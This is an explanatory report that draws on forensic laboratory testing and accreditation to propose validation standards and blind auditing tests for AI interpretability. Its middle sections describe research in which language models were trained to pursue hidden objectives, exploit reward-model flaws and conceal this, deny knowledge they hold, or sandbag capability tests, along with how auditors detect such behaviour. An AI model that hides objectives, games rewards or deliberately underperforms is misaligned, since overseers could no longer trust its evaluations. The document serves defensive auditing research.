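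A team can check for this with little extra work by randomising the weights of a copy of its model, running exactly the same analysis on it, and reporting both results. Suppose a deception probe separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.85 on the real model and 0.80 on the random copy. Most of the probe's success then comes from the wording of the answers. The *Dead Salmons* paper also suggests randomising a single block of the network, or using a partly trained version, to find where or when a pattern arose. Such tests have ruled out some false discoveries from probing and greatly reduced the estimated size of many of the remaining effects.

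However, comparison with a random copy of the network is a weak test. It can show that an explanation would fit anything, but it can't help researchers choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network well.

### Two accounts of one small network

Researchers ran into this difficulty with a network small enough for them to check every possible input. In one version of the task, the network is given two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that results from doing one and then the other. Mathematicians call combining them this way a group operation. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

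In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and in effect multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues proposed that the networks sort rearrangements into overlapping sets, such as all those that move the first object to third place, and combine the sets to narrow down the answer. Both papers passed peer review. In 2025, Wu and colleagues gave a more complete account that partly unified the two.

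Lan and colleagues open their case for an audit system with this dispute. They say both earlier accounts were partly right, but nobody could compare them directly because the experiments used methods that were too different. Peer reviewers had judged each paper on its own terms.

Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation more strictly by turning it into a mathematical proof of how accurate a network must be. The proof fails if the explanation leaves out something important. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on the five-object task, while the two earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. This is impressive, but even the best explanation of a toy network could not guarantee that accuracy for the other 55%. Nobody can check every input to a model like Mythos 5 or prove anything comparable about it.

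### A proposal to review continuously

Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers post results that don't fit into papers, including failed replications, small corrections and half-finished experiments. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across blog comments and chat servers. They cite a LessWrong comment reporting that, when rechecked, a well-known explanation of how GPT-2 small completes certain sentences accounted for less of the behaviour than the original paper's measure had suggested. A newcomer could easily miss that comment.

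Guidelines would grow out of these discussions in three stages:

1. A researcher proposes a rule, such as always running a particular test, and links to experiments in which it mattered.
2. Others argue about the rule on the same page and add evidence for or against it.
3. Professional auditors draw on the pages when they choose their standards, and follow later changes.

The platform would also trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that it could warn followers when one of those experiments or assumptions fails.

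In an invented example from the paper, an auditor checks researchers' claim to have found the parts of a model that flag heart attacks in descriptions of patients. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones restore a particular answer. The auditor repeats the experiment and gets similar results. But the researchers had measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". When the auditor compares the model's raw scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important parts turn out to have no effect, so the claim is wrong even though the result was reproducible.

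Lan and colleagues answer five objections to standards:

- **Practical success is enough.** If steering a model works, guidelines seem unnecessary. They reply that somebody still has to define "works", and that a benchmark may miss the cases that matter in use.
- **Standards restrict research.** They would justify each rule with evidence and encourage the community to remove any that prove arbitrary.
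- **Good practice is too hard to define.** Guidelines need not set exact thresholds. Where a team cannot follow one, the audit can record greater uncertainty.
- **It is too early.** They are asking researchers to start an open process now, not to adopt a finished framework. If the field waits, it may become too large and varied to organise.
- **Methods change too fast.** General approaches such as patching and steering will last, much as good habits in software engineering have outlasted particular tools.

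The last reply is only partly convincing. Patching may well still be in use in ten years, but the metrics for scoring a method can become obsolete much sooner. A standard that required TPP scores because everyone used SAEBench would have forced researchers to report a number that can get worse as an SAE improves.

The answer to the objection that "it is too early" works only if people treat draft guidelines as provisional. Lan and colleagues warn about untested audit systems, but a developer under pressure to publish a system card could still cite a draft guideline as if it were settled. Their platform also needs volunteers, whom they admit they have not yet recruited. Volunteers cannot repeat an experiment on a model whose weights are private, so the platform would work best for the claims that matter least to a decision about releasing a new model.

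### What the bite-mark guidelines achieved

Bite-mark comparison had professional guidelines long before it had good evidence, which makes it a useful test for both sides of this argument. Forensic dentists compare an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies these dentists, has issued guidelines since the 1980s on how to collect, photograph and compare the evidence, and how to word the conclusion.

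NIST's 2023 review of bitemark analysis found that the data did not support any of the field's three main premises. Researchers had not shown that the pattern of a person's front teeth is unique, that skin records this pattern consistently, or that examiners can analyse a mark accurately enough to say who could or could not have made it. OSAC has since closed its dental subcommittee.

Forensic examiners can follow the same procedure and still disagree. The 2016 PCAST report describes a study in which certified dentists answered three questions about photographs of 100 injuries, using a decision tree developed by their certifying board. The first question was whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite mark. The 38 examiners who finished the study agreed unanimously on that question in 4 of the 100 cases. At least 90% of them agreed on all three questions in 8 cases.

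The history of bite-mark comparison supports the people who worry about premature standards. Certification and written guidelines made it look like an established discipline without requiring anyone to test whether it worked. Lan and colleagues' proposal differs in an important way, because they want evidence behind each guideline. But they also rely on expert support and votes, and the bite-mark guidelines had expert support too.

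The same history gives little reason to delay writing standards. A California court accepted bite-mark evidence in 1975, the year before the board was founded, so the lack of guidelines did not keep weak evidence out of court. AI developers have likewise started to cite model internals before any standard exists.

Some of the board's guidance was also useful whether or not dentists could identify a biter. The board told investigators to photograph an injury next to a scale, and the L-shaped ruler it helped develop is still widely used in forensic photography. A good photograph lets somebody else check the work later. But the board needed evidence before it set the permitted conclusions, because it was telling dentists how confident to sound without showing that such confidence was justified.

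### What can interpretability researchers settle now?

Researchers can agree on terms before they know which methods work. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four kinds of claim about SAE features: what a feature responds to, what it predicts, what part it plays in the model's computation, and whether editing it controls behaviour. For each, they describe weak, moderate and stronger evidence. A few chosen passages are weak evidence for a label describing what a feature responds to. The evidence is moderate if the label correctly predicts the feature's activity on new passages, and stronger if it also passes tests with passages chosen to mislead. With these terms, a developer could state in a system card that the evidence for the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" is weak, and readers would know what that meant.

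Reporting rules can also come early, and they would produce the evidence that a later standard needs. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist and a stability check for automated labels. Their results suggest that any such checklist should include the texts, the draw of passages, the model that wrote the labels and the exact scoring method. Teams should also report how much a score changes over several draws, and the score from a random copy of the model.

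Shared test materials are the third thing worth building now. NIST put the MIX13 data online, and laboratories have used them for training ever since. Interpretability researchers can make similar sets from small networks built to work in a known way, or from artificial activations with known features. Chanin used such activations to check some of the SAEBench metrics. Several teams could then analyse the same files without seeing each other's work. Such a study would measure differences between teams, which the SAE studies could not do.

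A list of approved methods should wait for results of that kind, and so should numerical thresholds, such as a minimum score for a label or the probe reading that counts as deception. If a feature's score depends mostly on which passages the software drew, the same label could pass a threshold of 0.8 on one run and fail it on the next.

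## What do proficiency tests show, and could interpretability teams take them?

A proficiency test checks only whether a laboratory or examiner gets the right answer, so it is narrower than an interlaboratory study such as MIX13. Laboratories must take such tests to gain accreditation. The National Academies reported in 2009 that FBI rules required DNA examiners to take two a year from an outside provider. In 2011 the tests cost a laboratory about $1,000 per analyst per year, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Strengthening the Forensic Sciences* (2014), a White House response to the 2009 report.

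### How a commercial test works

For a firearms test, a commercial provider fires several guns and collects the cartridge cases. It mails each participant a set prepared in the same way, with some cases from one gun, a few others of undisclosed origin, and a short crime scenario. The examiner decides which of the unknown cases came from the first gun and returns the answers by a deadline. The provider checks them against its record of which gun fired each case, then publishes everyone's answers under code numbers. A laboratory that made an error has to find out why and explain it to its accreditor.

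Test providers can seek accreditation under the international standard ISO/IEC 17043. A provider has to show that all the sets are sufficiently alike and will not change before the deadline, since a laboratory might otherwise fail because of a worse sample. It also has to justify how it determined the right answer and guard against participants sharing their answers. The National Science and Technology Council adds that accreditors look at how the provider analyses results, communicates with participants and protects their confidentiality. In 2010, its forensic subcommittee knew of 14 providers and found none with this accreditation. By November 2013, one accrediting body had approved seven.

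### Why a pass may mean little

Critics say that the tests are too easy and that examiners know they are taking them. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) cite a series of papers that make the first complaint in *Blind testing in firearms*. They note that a firearms test typically contains only bullets or only cartridge cases, and that the expected answer is nearly always an identification or an exclusion. Examiners seldom have to recognise that a bullet is too damaged to support either conclusion. The providers have little commercial reason to change this, because their customers are the laboratories that would fail harder tests. The president of Collaborative Testing Services, a large US provider, told the National Commission on Forensic Science in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community", a remark PCAST quoted in its report.

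The second complaint is that analysts recognise a test at once because its packaging and paperwork differ from those of routine work. The best evidence that this matters dates from 1977, when the organisers of a national study sent laboratories some declared tests and some samples disguised as routine work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that both false positives and false negatives were more frequent on the disguised samples.

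Collaborative Testing Services has replied that nobody should use its results as error rates, because it does not control who takes the tests or how, and the National Science and Technology Council agrees. Test samples usually lack the contaminants found in real ones, which makes the error rate look too low, but trainees also take the tests, which makes it look too high. These are fair reasons not to quote a pass rate in court, but they don't answer the complaint that the tests are too easy. A test that nearly everyone passes cannot show which laboratories need help.

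The obvious remedy is to test analysts without telling them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that several national organisations have recommended such blind tests. But in a 2002 census, only about a quarter of the 274 publicly funded laboratories that reported proficiency testing used any.

### Secret tests in Houston

In 2002, problems came to light at Houston's police laboratory, including badly trained staff and invented results. The Houston Forensic Science Center later replaced it, and in September 2015 the center began slipping test cases into its ordinary work. Hundl and colleagues, who helped run the programme, describe how it works.

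A quality team, separate from the analysts, invents a suspect with an online name generator, picks a Houston address from an online map, and gets a real case number from the police records system. Depending on the lab section, the evidence may be blood with a known alcohol content, drugs that the police were about to destroy, or a staff member's fingerprints, filed under a false name in the local database. The team takes the package to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence. The request for analysis carries the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. The team warns the officer about the test, because otherwise the officer might give it away when an analyst phones with a question.

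The programme aims to submit blind cases equal to about 5% of each section's completed cases. The team submitted 973 blind cases by the end of 2018, and 350 in 2024 alone, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026). Of the 901 blind cases that analysts had completed by the end of 2018, 40 were firearms verifications in which the second examiner knew about the exercise but could not see the first examiner's conclusion. The other 861 were meant to pass as real work.

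| Section | Completed | Noticed by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 |

Analysts realized that 51 of the 861 cases, about 6%, were tests. Some noticed forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality team began writing with their non-dominant hands. One found fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. A firearms examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly identified the case as a test, although she had never examined that gun before. Analysts who identify a test win a coffee-shop gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a test pay a dollar. The true share may be higher because the count leaves out tests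 that analysts suspected but didn't report.

The center rated all 901 results satisfactory. Two unexpected results came from the quality team's own mistakes. It had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and it had put too little PCP on a cigarette for anyone to detect. Analysts made mistakes in two other cases. One captured only part of a set of text messages, and in the other case the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. The center changed its procedures after each mistake but counted neither as a failure. Despite the perfect record, the two examiners at first reached different conclusions in 8 of the 40 blind verifications.

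In toxicology, the center could count false positives because some samples contained no alcohol. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* covers 317 cases up to July 2018, 89 of them without alcohol. Analysts did not report alcohol in any of the 89. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The firearms results are harder to interpret. Neuman and colleagues cover 51 blind cases completed by 11 examiners between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made no false identifications or false exclusions, but they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive, an answer the center accepts as satisfactory. In *Blind testing in firearms*, 143 comparisons involved items from different guns, and examiners excluded only 37 of them. The upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 2% if all 143 comparisons are counted, but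 about 8% if only the 37 definite answers are. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the comparisons came from the same few cases. The center deliberately submits difficult evidence, so the inconclusive rate does not describe its ordinary casework.

### Do examiners behave differently when they spot a test?

Some firearms examiners noticed when they were being tested, which allowed an unplanned comparison. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025) compares their answers on tests they had spotted with their answers on tests they had not. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote it with the center's head, Peter Stout, and others. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew they were being tested. This supports the suspicion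 that volunteers in black-box studies avoid errors by answering "inconclusive".

The finding is plausible, but the data behind it are thin. Only three of the 11 examiners had spotted a test. The tests they spotted were not a random sample, because a gun from the center's own reference collection is easier to recognise and might also leave marks that are harder to compare. Stout told Undark that the programme was set up for quality control and that its results might not extend to the roughly 900 firearms examiners he estimates work in the country. Other researchers raised objections, and the journal's editor said it had opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, argued in a letter to the journal that the data refute black-box studies as conducted so far. Three examiners in one laboratory are too few to support that conclusion, but their results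 are a good reason to run the next studies blind.

### What blind testing costs

Blind testing was cheaper than many laboratories had assumed. Hundl and colleagues' figures for 2018 add up to about $30,000 for supplies, nearly all of it for tubes of blood, compared with about $28,000 for the center's commercial tests. The firearms section spent nothing because its managers made the evidence in-house. Labour is the larger expense. Hundl and colleagues report that five people contributed alongside their other duties, and they estimate that a laboratory would need at least two full-time staff. The police would also have to let the laboratory use their records system, property room and officers' names.

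Test samples were hard to disguise as real evidence in the disciplines where casework varies most. Stout told Undark that his staff were still trying to make bullets that look as if they had gone through a person and hit a wall. The team also cannot let invented DNA profiles enter the national database, so the biology tests stop before the database search that a real case might need.

### The nearest thing interpretability has

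In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden objective into a model and other teams try to find the objective. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic.

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in such reward models, for example that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them and to hide this. It also exploited the remaining flaws, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as the researchers intended.

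Four teams who did not know about the model's objective had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data and could use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

This is good evidence that a skilled team can find a hidden objective, but we can learn little from it about interpretability. The winning teams used the SAE, but they also attacked the model with unusual prompts and searched its training data, so nobody can tell how they would have done with the activations alone. And if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. Marks and colleagues then compared eight techniques in a second study, but the researchers already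 knew the answer, so the study could show what a technique can reveal but not whether a team would have recognised it.

Later work has used AI agents as auditors, so the game can be repeated many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues gave an agent an SAE and other tools to audit the same model. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. This rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts.

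### Do the interpretability tools help?

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues have since compared the tools directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), on models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. In most of their tests, a simpler method worked best. They wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue, which needs no access to activations. SAEs and a related tool also helped auditors.

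*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is the largest comparison, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated many varied prompts and examined the replies. Some tools gave useful evidence when tested alone but didn't make the agent more successful, apparently because it couldn't draw the right conclusion from the evidence. PCAST's distinction between a valid method and a valid result applies too, since a team can misread the output of a good tool. A human specialist might use an SAE better than the agent did.

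A more basic defect of most of these games is that every model in them has something wrong with it, and the auditors usually know that. A team that always reported a hidden objective would never raise a false alarm, because none of the models are clean.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black, Bowen and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations, is an exception. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. One team prepared five models, only some of which were sandbagging, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team read the models' answers, examined their activations and trained them further to bring out hidden ability, but could not reliably tell which were sandbagging. Further training did restore the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement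 did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Five models are too few for a useful error rate, but this problem would not have shown up in a game where every model was sandbagging.

### Have government institutes compared their evaluators?

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and in 2024 these institutes formed an international network. The network's joint testing exercises resemble MIX13 more than a proficiency test, because several evaluators examine the same model without an agreed right answer for the exercise as a whole.

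In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts not in a supplied text, and on performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result. A second exercise, in 2025, covered two models in ten languages. The third, later that year, tested AI agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or could carry out cyberattacks. Settings such as the number of attempts allowed again affected the agents' scores.

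All three exercises relied on what the models wrote or did, and none compared readings of their activations. The institutes still have much of what an organiser would need: staff in several countries, experience agreeing on a common procedure, and no product of their own to defend. They could send each other a model with public weights and check whether their probes agree.

### A test for interpretability teams

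Parts of this would be easier than in forensic science. A provider of firearms tests has to worry that one laboratory's cartridge case carries fainter marks than another's, whereas every interpretability team can receive exactly the same file. The test might run as follows:

1. The organiser takes several different models with public weights and makes 40 altered copies. Twenty receive a hidden objective, with a wide range of objectives and of methods for planting them. The other twenty receive the same amount of training on harmless material.
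2. A second group checks that each planted behaviour is present and that the clean copies do not show it.
3. Every team receives all 40 copies under code names, and nobody tells it how many are clean.
4. For each copy, the team reports a hidden objective, no hidden objective or an inconclusive result. If it reports an objective, it has to say what the objective is and give its evidence.
5. The organiser decides by lot which teams may examine activations and which may only read outputs. All have the same time and computing budget.
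6. Judges who do not know which team wrote a report compare it with the answer, and the organiser publishes all the counts, including the inconclusive results.

Without the harmless training in the first step, a team might pass just by detecting that somebody had recently trained the model, much as a forensic analyst might recognize a test case by its neat handwriting. The check in the second step guards against mistakes like the one that contaminated Houston's cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The lottery in the fifth step would show what the interpretability tools add, which the original auditing game could not.

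A test with forty copies could identify a team that constantly raises false alarms, but it couldn't prove that a team rarely raises them. A team with no false alarms on twenty clean copies could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. To lower that upper bound to 5%, the organiser would need about 60 clean copies, and more if copies of the same original model tend to cause the same mistakes.

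Teams would know they were taking this test. A developer could get closer to Houston's programme if its interpretability team routinely examined many snapshots of a model during training. Staff outside the team could then occasionally slip in an altered snapshot. They would have to keep it separate from anything the company might release, much as Houston keeps its invented profiles out of the national DNA database.

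### What would a score establish?

A good score would show that the team could find certain kinds of planted objective, in certain models, with the tools it had at the time. It would not measure how likely the team would be to find an objective that arose by accident during ordinary training.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise unintentionally. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference in activations revealed the subject even when the models were reading unrelated text. The trace weakened when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training material. An objective that develops gradually over months of varied training may leave no such trace, and an auditor may have no earlier version of the model without the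 objective to use for comparison.

Planted objectives can also be harder to find than accidental faults, because researchers can train a model to resist auditors, whereas questioning the model might be enough to reveal an accidental fault. *AuditBench* found that results varied greatly with the method of planting. Models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples, and training models not to confess made them harder to audit. The organiser of a test could therefore raise or lower everyone's score by changing the training method, which is one reason to use several methods and report the results for each.

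The share of clean models in the test also affects how often an alarm is correct. Suppose a team detects 80% of planted objectives and raises false alarms on 10% of clean models. If half the models in the test are clean, about 89% of the team's alarms will be correct. If only one in 50 real models had a hidden objective, about 14% would be correct, even with the same detection and false alarm rates. A developer that quoted the 89% figure in a system card would greatly overstate the probability that its flagged model had a hidden objective.

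A poor score is easier to interpret than a good one. If a team misses most of the objectives that other researchers have planted with standard methods, its failure to find a hidden objective in a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

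## What does accreditation certify, and has it prevented failures?

An accreditor checks a laboratory's proficiency test results, staff records, equipment, methods and paperwork before declaring it competent. Most public crime laboratories in the United States are now accredited, but serious failures have come to light in the past six years at laboratories in Colorado and Washington, DC that were also accredited.

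### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

ISO/IEC 17025, last revised in 2017, applies to laboratories that test concrete or drinking water as well as to forensic laboratories, so its requirements are general. Seven of them matter most here.

To meet the impartiality requirement, a laboratory has to keep looking for pressures that could influence its results, including pressure from its owners, and show how it limits them. A police department can therefore run an accredited laboratory.

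The laboratory decides what education, training and skill each job needs, authorises named people to do particular tasks, and monitors their work. It must also check that each instrument works before using it, calibrate it if accuracy depends on calibration, and record details such as the software version.

A laboratory that adopts a published method must verify that it can perform the method properly. If the laboratory invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended purpose, it must validate that method as extensively as the application requires. As with the DNA software standard, the amount of validation depends largely on who decides what is required.

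Laboratories must also evaluate measurement uncertainty, meaning how far a result could be from the true value. This is straightforward for blood alcohol, because the result is a number and the laboratory can attach a margin to it. A fingerprint comparison produces a conclusion rather than a number, and ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't specify a black-box study to estimate how often such conclusions are wrong.

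Records must contain enough detail for somebody to repeat the work. If an analyst changes a record, the laboratory must keep both versions and note the date, what changed and who changed it. Corrective action means finding the cause of a fault, checking whether the same fault exists elsewhere, fixing it and later confirming that the fix worked.

### What an assessor looks at

Accreditation covers only the tests listed in a public document called the scope. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB, 2020) issued a scope for the District of Columbia's laboratory that lists the type of examination, the item and the equipment for each discipline. Under digital evidence, for example, the laboratory could extract "digital data" with a "software program". The entry doesn't name the program, give an error rate or describe how damaged a device could be before the method failed.

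ANAB, the largest accreditor of its kind in North America, absorbed ASCLD/LAB, the main American accreditor of crime laboratories, in 2016. *Strengthening Oversight of Forensic Science Practice*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, describes how ASCLD/LAB worked at the time. Inspectors had to complete a training course and work in an accredited laboratory. They checked that a laboratory had validated its procedures, documented its examinations, monitored its staff's testimony and reviewed some of each examiner's work.

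ASCLD/LAB accreditation lasted five years. Assessors visited laboratories working to ISO/IEC 17025 every year in between to follow up known problems or check selected requirements. Laboratories had to report any substantial breach within 30 days of finding it. ASCLD/LAB could order an extra inspection if somebody raised a serious concern, and could impose sanctions, which the laboratory could appeal.

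This arrangement relies heavily on the laboratory, whose own staff do most of the checking and whose managers decide what counts as a breach worth reporting. Assessors can test some of these checks and decisions, but they see a small share of the casework and usually visit by appointment.

DNA laboratories must also follow the FBI's quality assurance standards to enter profiles in the national database, as the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026) explains. A laboratory that lost accreditation would lose access to that database.

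### How many laboratories are accredited?

In the latest federal census, which covers 2020, 90.4% of public crime laboratories held accreditation in at least one discipline, up from 88.4% in 2014 (Brooks, 2023, *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020*). The National Academies put the 2005 figure at about 81%. Most of the growth came without a national requirement, although access to the DNA database gave many laboratories a strong reason to apply.

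| Type of laboratory, 2020 | Accredited in at least one discipline |
|---|---|
| State | 98% |
| Federal | 94% |
| County | 86% |
| Municipal | 82% |
| Fewer than 10 full-time staff | 64% |

A laboratory accredited for DNA but not for firearms counts as accredited in these figures. The census also leaves out police units that aren't crime laboratories. The 2009 chapter reported that about two-thirds of fingerprint analysis took place outside crime laboratories. In a survey of an association whose members tend to work in such settings, only 15% of respondents were accredited. Those figures are old, but they show that much forensic work can go unassessed even when most laboratories are accredited.

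### How an intern found fifteen years of altered data

Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation for 29 years and became its leading DNA analyst. She pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. In September a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison, according to KUNC's *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026).

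According to *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024), the bureau's internal affairs report, the discovery came in September 2023, when an intern was collecting old data to find out whether certain swabs in sexual assault kits were scientifically useful. The laboratory measures the DNA in a sample by copying it repeatedly and counting the cycles until the signal crosses a threshold. The instrument calculates the quantity of DNA from that number. In one of Woods's 2018 cases, the intern saw a cycle number for male DNA but no quantity.

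The manufacturer confirmed that the instrument could not produce one without the other. The readings went from the instrument into a spreadsheet, where an analyst could delete a value. The case management system kept an audit trail of uploaded versions, but it would not have shown a deletion made before the first upload.

Within ten days, staff had found more than 30 cases with apparently deleted data. In some cases, Woods had removed data and incorrectly reported that there was no male DNA. Other cases appeared to involve tampering with reagent blanks, which are controls containing the chemicals but no evidence. DNA in a blank suggests contamination, and the analyst has to investigate it. By January 2024, the bureau had found anomalies in 652 cases from 2008 to 2023. The count later reached 1,045 problems, affecting roughly one in ten of the cases Woods had worked on, according to Colorado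 Politics' *Missy Woods to be sentenced Tuesday* (2026).

Even that count may be incomplete. The bureau does not list Michael Clark's case among those Woods tainted, but a court vacated his murder conviction in 2025 after an independent laboratory retested the DNA and got results inconsistent with some of her conclusions. Clark had spent more than 12 years in prison, and prosecutors plan to retry him.

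The laboratory had earlier missed a chance to stop Woods. A colleague questioned her testing in 2014. In July 2018 another scientist, reviewing her work, compared readings taken directly from the instrument with her spreadsheet and found that values were missing. According to notes from the time, a staff member reported that Woods had noticed a problem with one item and deleted the values because she did not want to go back and process it.

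Managers took her off casework, but she returned in November. The quality review stayed open until June 2021, when it recorded that a supervisor had confirmed no further instances "since the event in 2018".

That check fell short of proper corrective action. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to consider whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and anomalies in Woods's cases went back ten years before the 2018 incident. In 2023, staff searched old spreadsheets for missing quantities and found dozens of cases within days. The same search in 2018 would probably have exposed her then.

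An external assessor would have had more difficulty. If one in ten of Woods's cases had a problem, an assessor who picked five of her files at random would have had a 41% chance of including at least one problem case. The assessor would then have had to compare that file with the instrument's readings, as the reviewer did in 2018, because the spreadsheet alone might have looked normal.

The state later hired the consultancy Forward Resolutions to review the whole laboratory system. Its *Forensic Services Audit and Assessment Report* (2025) credits the former managers with progress in complying with quality standards. But staff told the reviewers that the same managers had valued output over thoroughness, ignored warnings and created a fear of retaliation. Woods was one of the most productive analysts, and some colleagues believed she achieved this by cutting corners.

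The consultants interviewed 136 staff members and 29 outsiders, such as judges and lawyers, but did not re-examine Woods's casework. They concluded that the Colorado laboratory was "not an outlier" nationally. They meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that other laboratories could have similar weaknesses.

The damage extended to people whose evidence Woods never handled, because the bureau moved all its DNA staff onto reviewing old cases and new ones piled up. By June 2025, DNA testing in a sexual assault case took 450 days on average, compared with the 60-day goal in state law. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor found that the average had fallen to 190 days by January 2026, after the bureau expanded its staff and paid private laboratories to take some of the work. KUNC reports that the whole response could cost the state more than $11 million.

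### How Washington's laboratory lost its accreditation

In January 2021, an ANAB vice president presented the accreditor's review of the firearms unit at the District of Columbia's Department of Forensic Sciences. The science advisory board heard that one aim was to assess staff competency, according to the department's *SAB WebEx Board Meeting Minutes* (2021). Less than three months later, ANAB suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation.

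The evidence came from outside the laboratory. The US Attorney's Office and the District's Attorney General, who both used the laboratory's results in prosecutions, had commissioned experts to examine the firearms unit's casework. Attorney General Karl Racine told the District's council that his office had received information that the unit's results were unreliable and that managers had concealed important facts about the problem. The experts recommended that the unit stop casework immediately.

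Criminal Legal News' *DC Department of Forensic Sciences Firearms Examination Unit Under Fire* quotes the laboratory's director, Jenifer Smith, who argued that the law required the laboratory to be independent of both prosecution and defence, and that only a national accreditor could audit it. This was a reasonable point about who should oversee a laboratory, but it did not address the experts' findings about the cartridge cases.

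ANAB relied on those findings when it acted. Its letter of April 2 (ANAB, 2021) cites credible evidence that the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information from the ANAB assessment team". ANAB withdrew accreditation a month later. An assessor can hardly evaluate an error that managers hide, but this is a serious limitation in a system that depends on laboratories to report their own breaches.

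The DC Department of Forensic Sciences explains that District law requires it to hold accreditation, so losing it stopped all the department's in-house forensic work, although the allegations mainly concerned firearms. WTOP's *Another unit of DC's long-troubled crime lab has been cleared to work* (2025) reports that the biology and chemistry units regained accreditation in late 2023 and the fingerprint unit in January 2025. An accreditor has a reason to hesitate before suspending a lab if it knows that doing so may halt a city's forensic work for years.

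Both cases had precedents. Forensic Resources' *The Lab Accreditation Process* recounts that ASCLD/LAB reaccredited the US Army's laboratory in 2006 after learning that the laboratory had poorly supervised a DNA analyst who falsified reports. San Francisco's laboratory gained accreditation in 2005 and later shut down after an analyst was found to have been stealing drugs. The article attributes such misses partly to how little assessors review.

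### Would these laboratories have been worse without it?

A list of failures in accredited laboratories cannot show that accreditation is useless. Suppose 90% of laboratories are accredited and accreditation halves the chance of a serious failure. Accredited laboratories would still account for about 82% of serious failures because they outnumber unaccredited ones nine to one.

The National Academies conceded in 2009 that accreditation cannot stop people who intentionally break the rules, but expected it to make violations less likely over time and to expose staff to other laboratories' practices and expectations. Houston's old police laboratory, which reported invented results, lacked even a quality assurance programme.

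Accreditation also deserves some credit in the Colorado case. Accreditors require technical review of colleagues' work, and a technical reviewer caught Woods in 2018. The laboratory had kept enough old data for an intern to notice the gap five years later. Forward Resolutions reports that once the problem was known, the danger of losing accreditation made it imperative to review old cases. Managers who might have preferred to deal quietly with one analyst had to find out how far the problem went.

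These benefits are plausible, but measuring them would require comparing results from accredited and unaccredited laboratories on the same blind samples. Brooks found that only 11% of public laboratories used blind tests in 2020, while 98% used declared ones.

Accreditation seems best at making a laboratory keep the records and run the checks that let an honest employee find mistakes. It works much less well when managers ignore that employee or hide what they found.

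### What changes when the rules are binding?

American medical laboratories have had a stricter system since 1988. The National Academies described it in 2009 as a possible model for forensic science. Federal law covered about 189,000 laboratories, with inspections every two years. Officials could suspend a laboratory that repeatedly failed proficiency tests, and people who intentionally broke the rules could face fines or prison. The government also had to publish an annual list of sanctioned laboratories.

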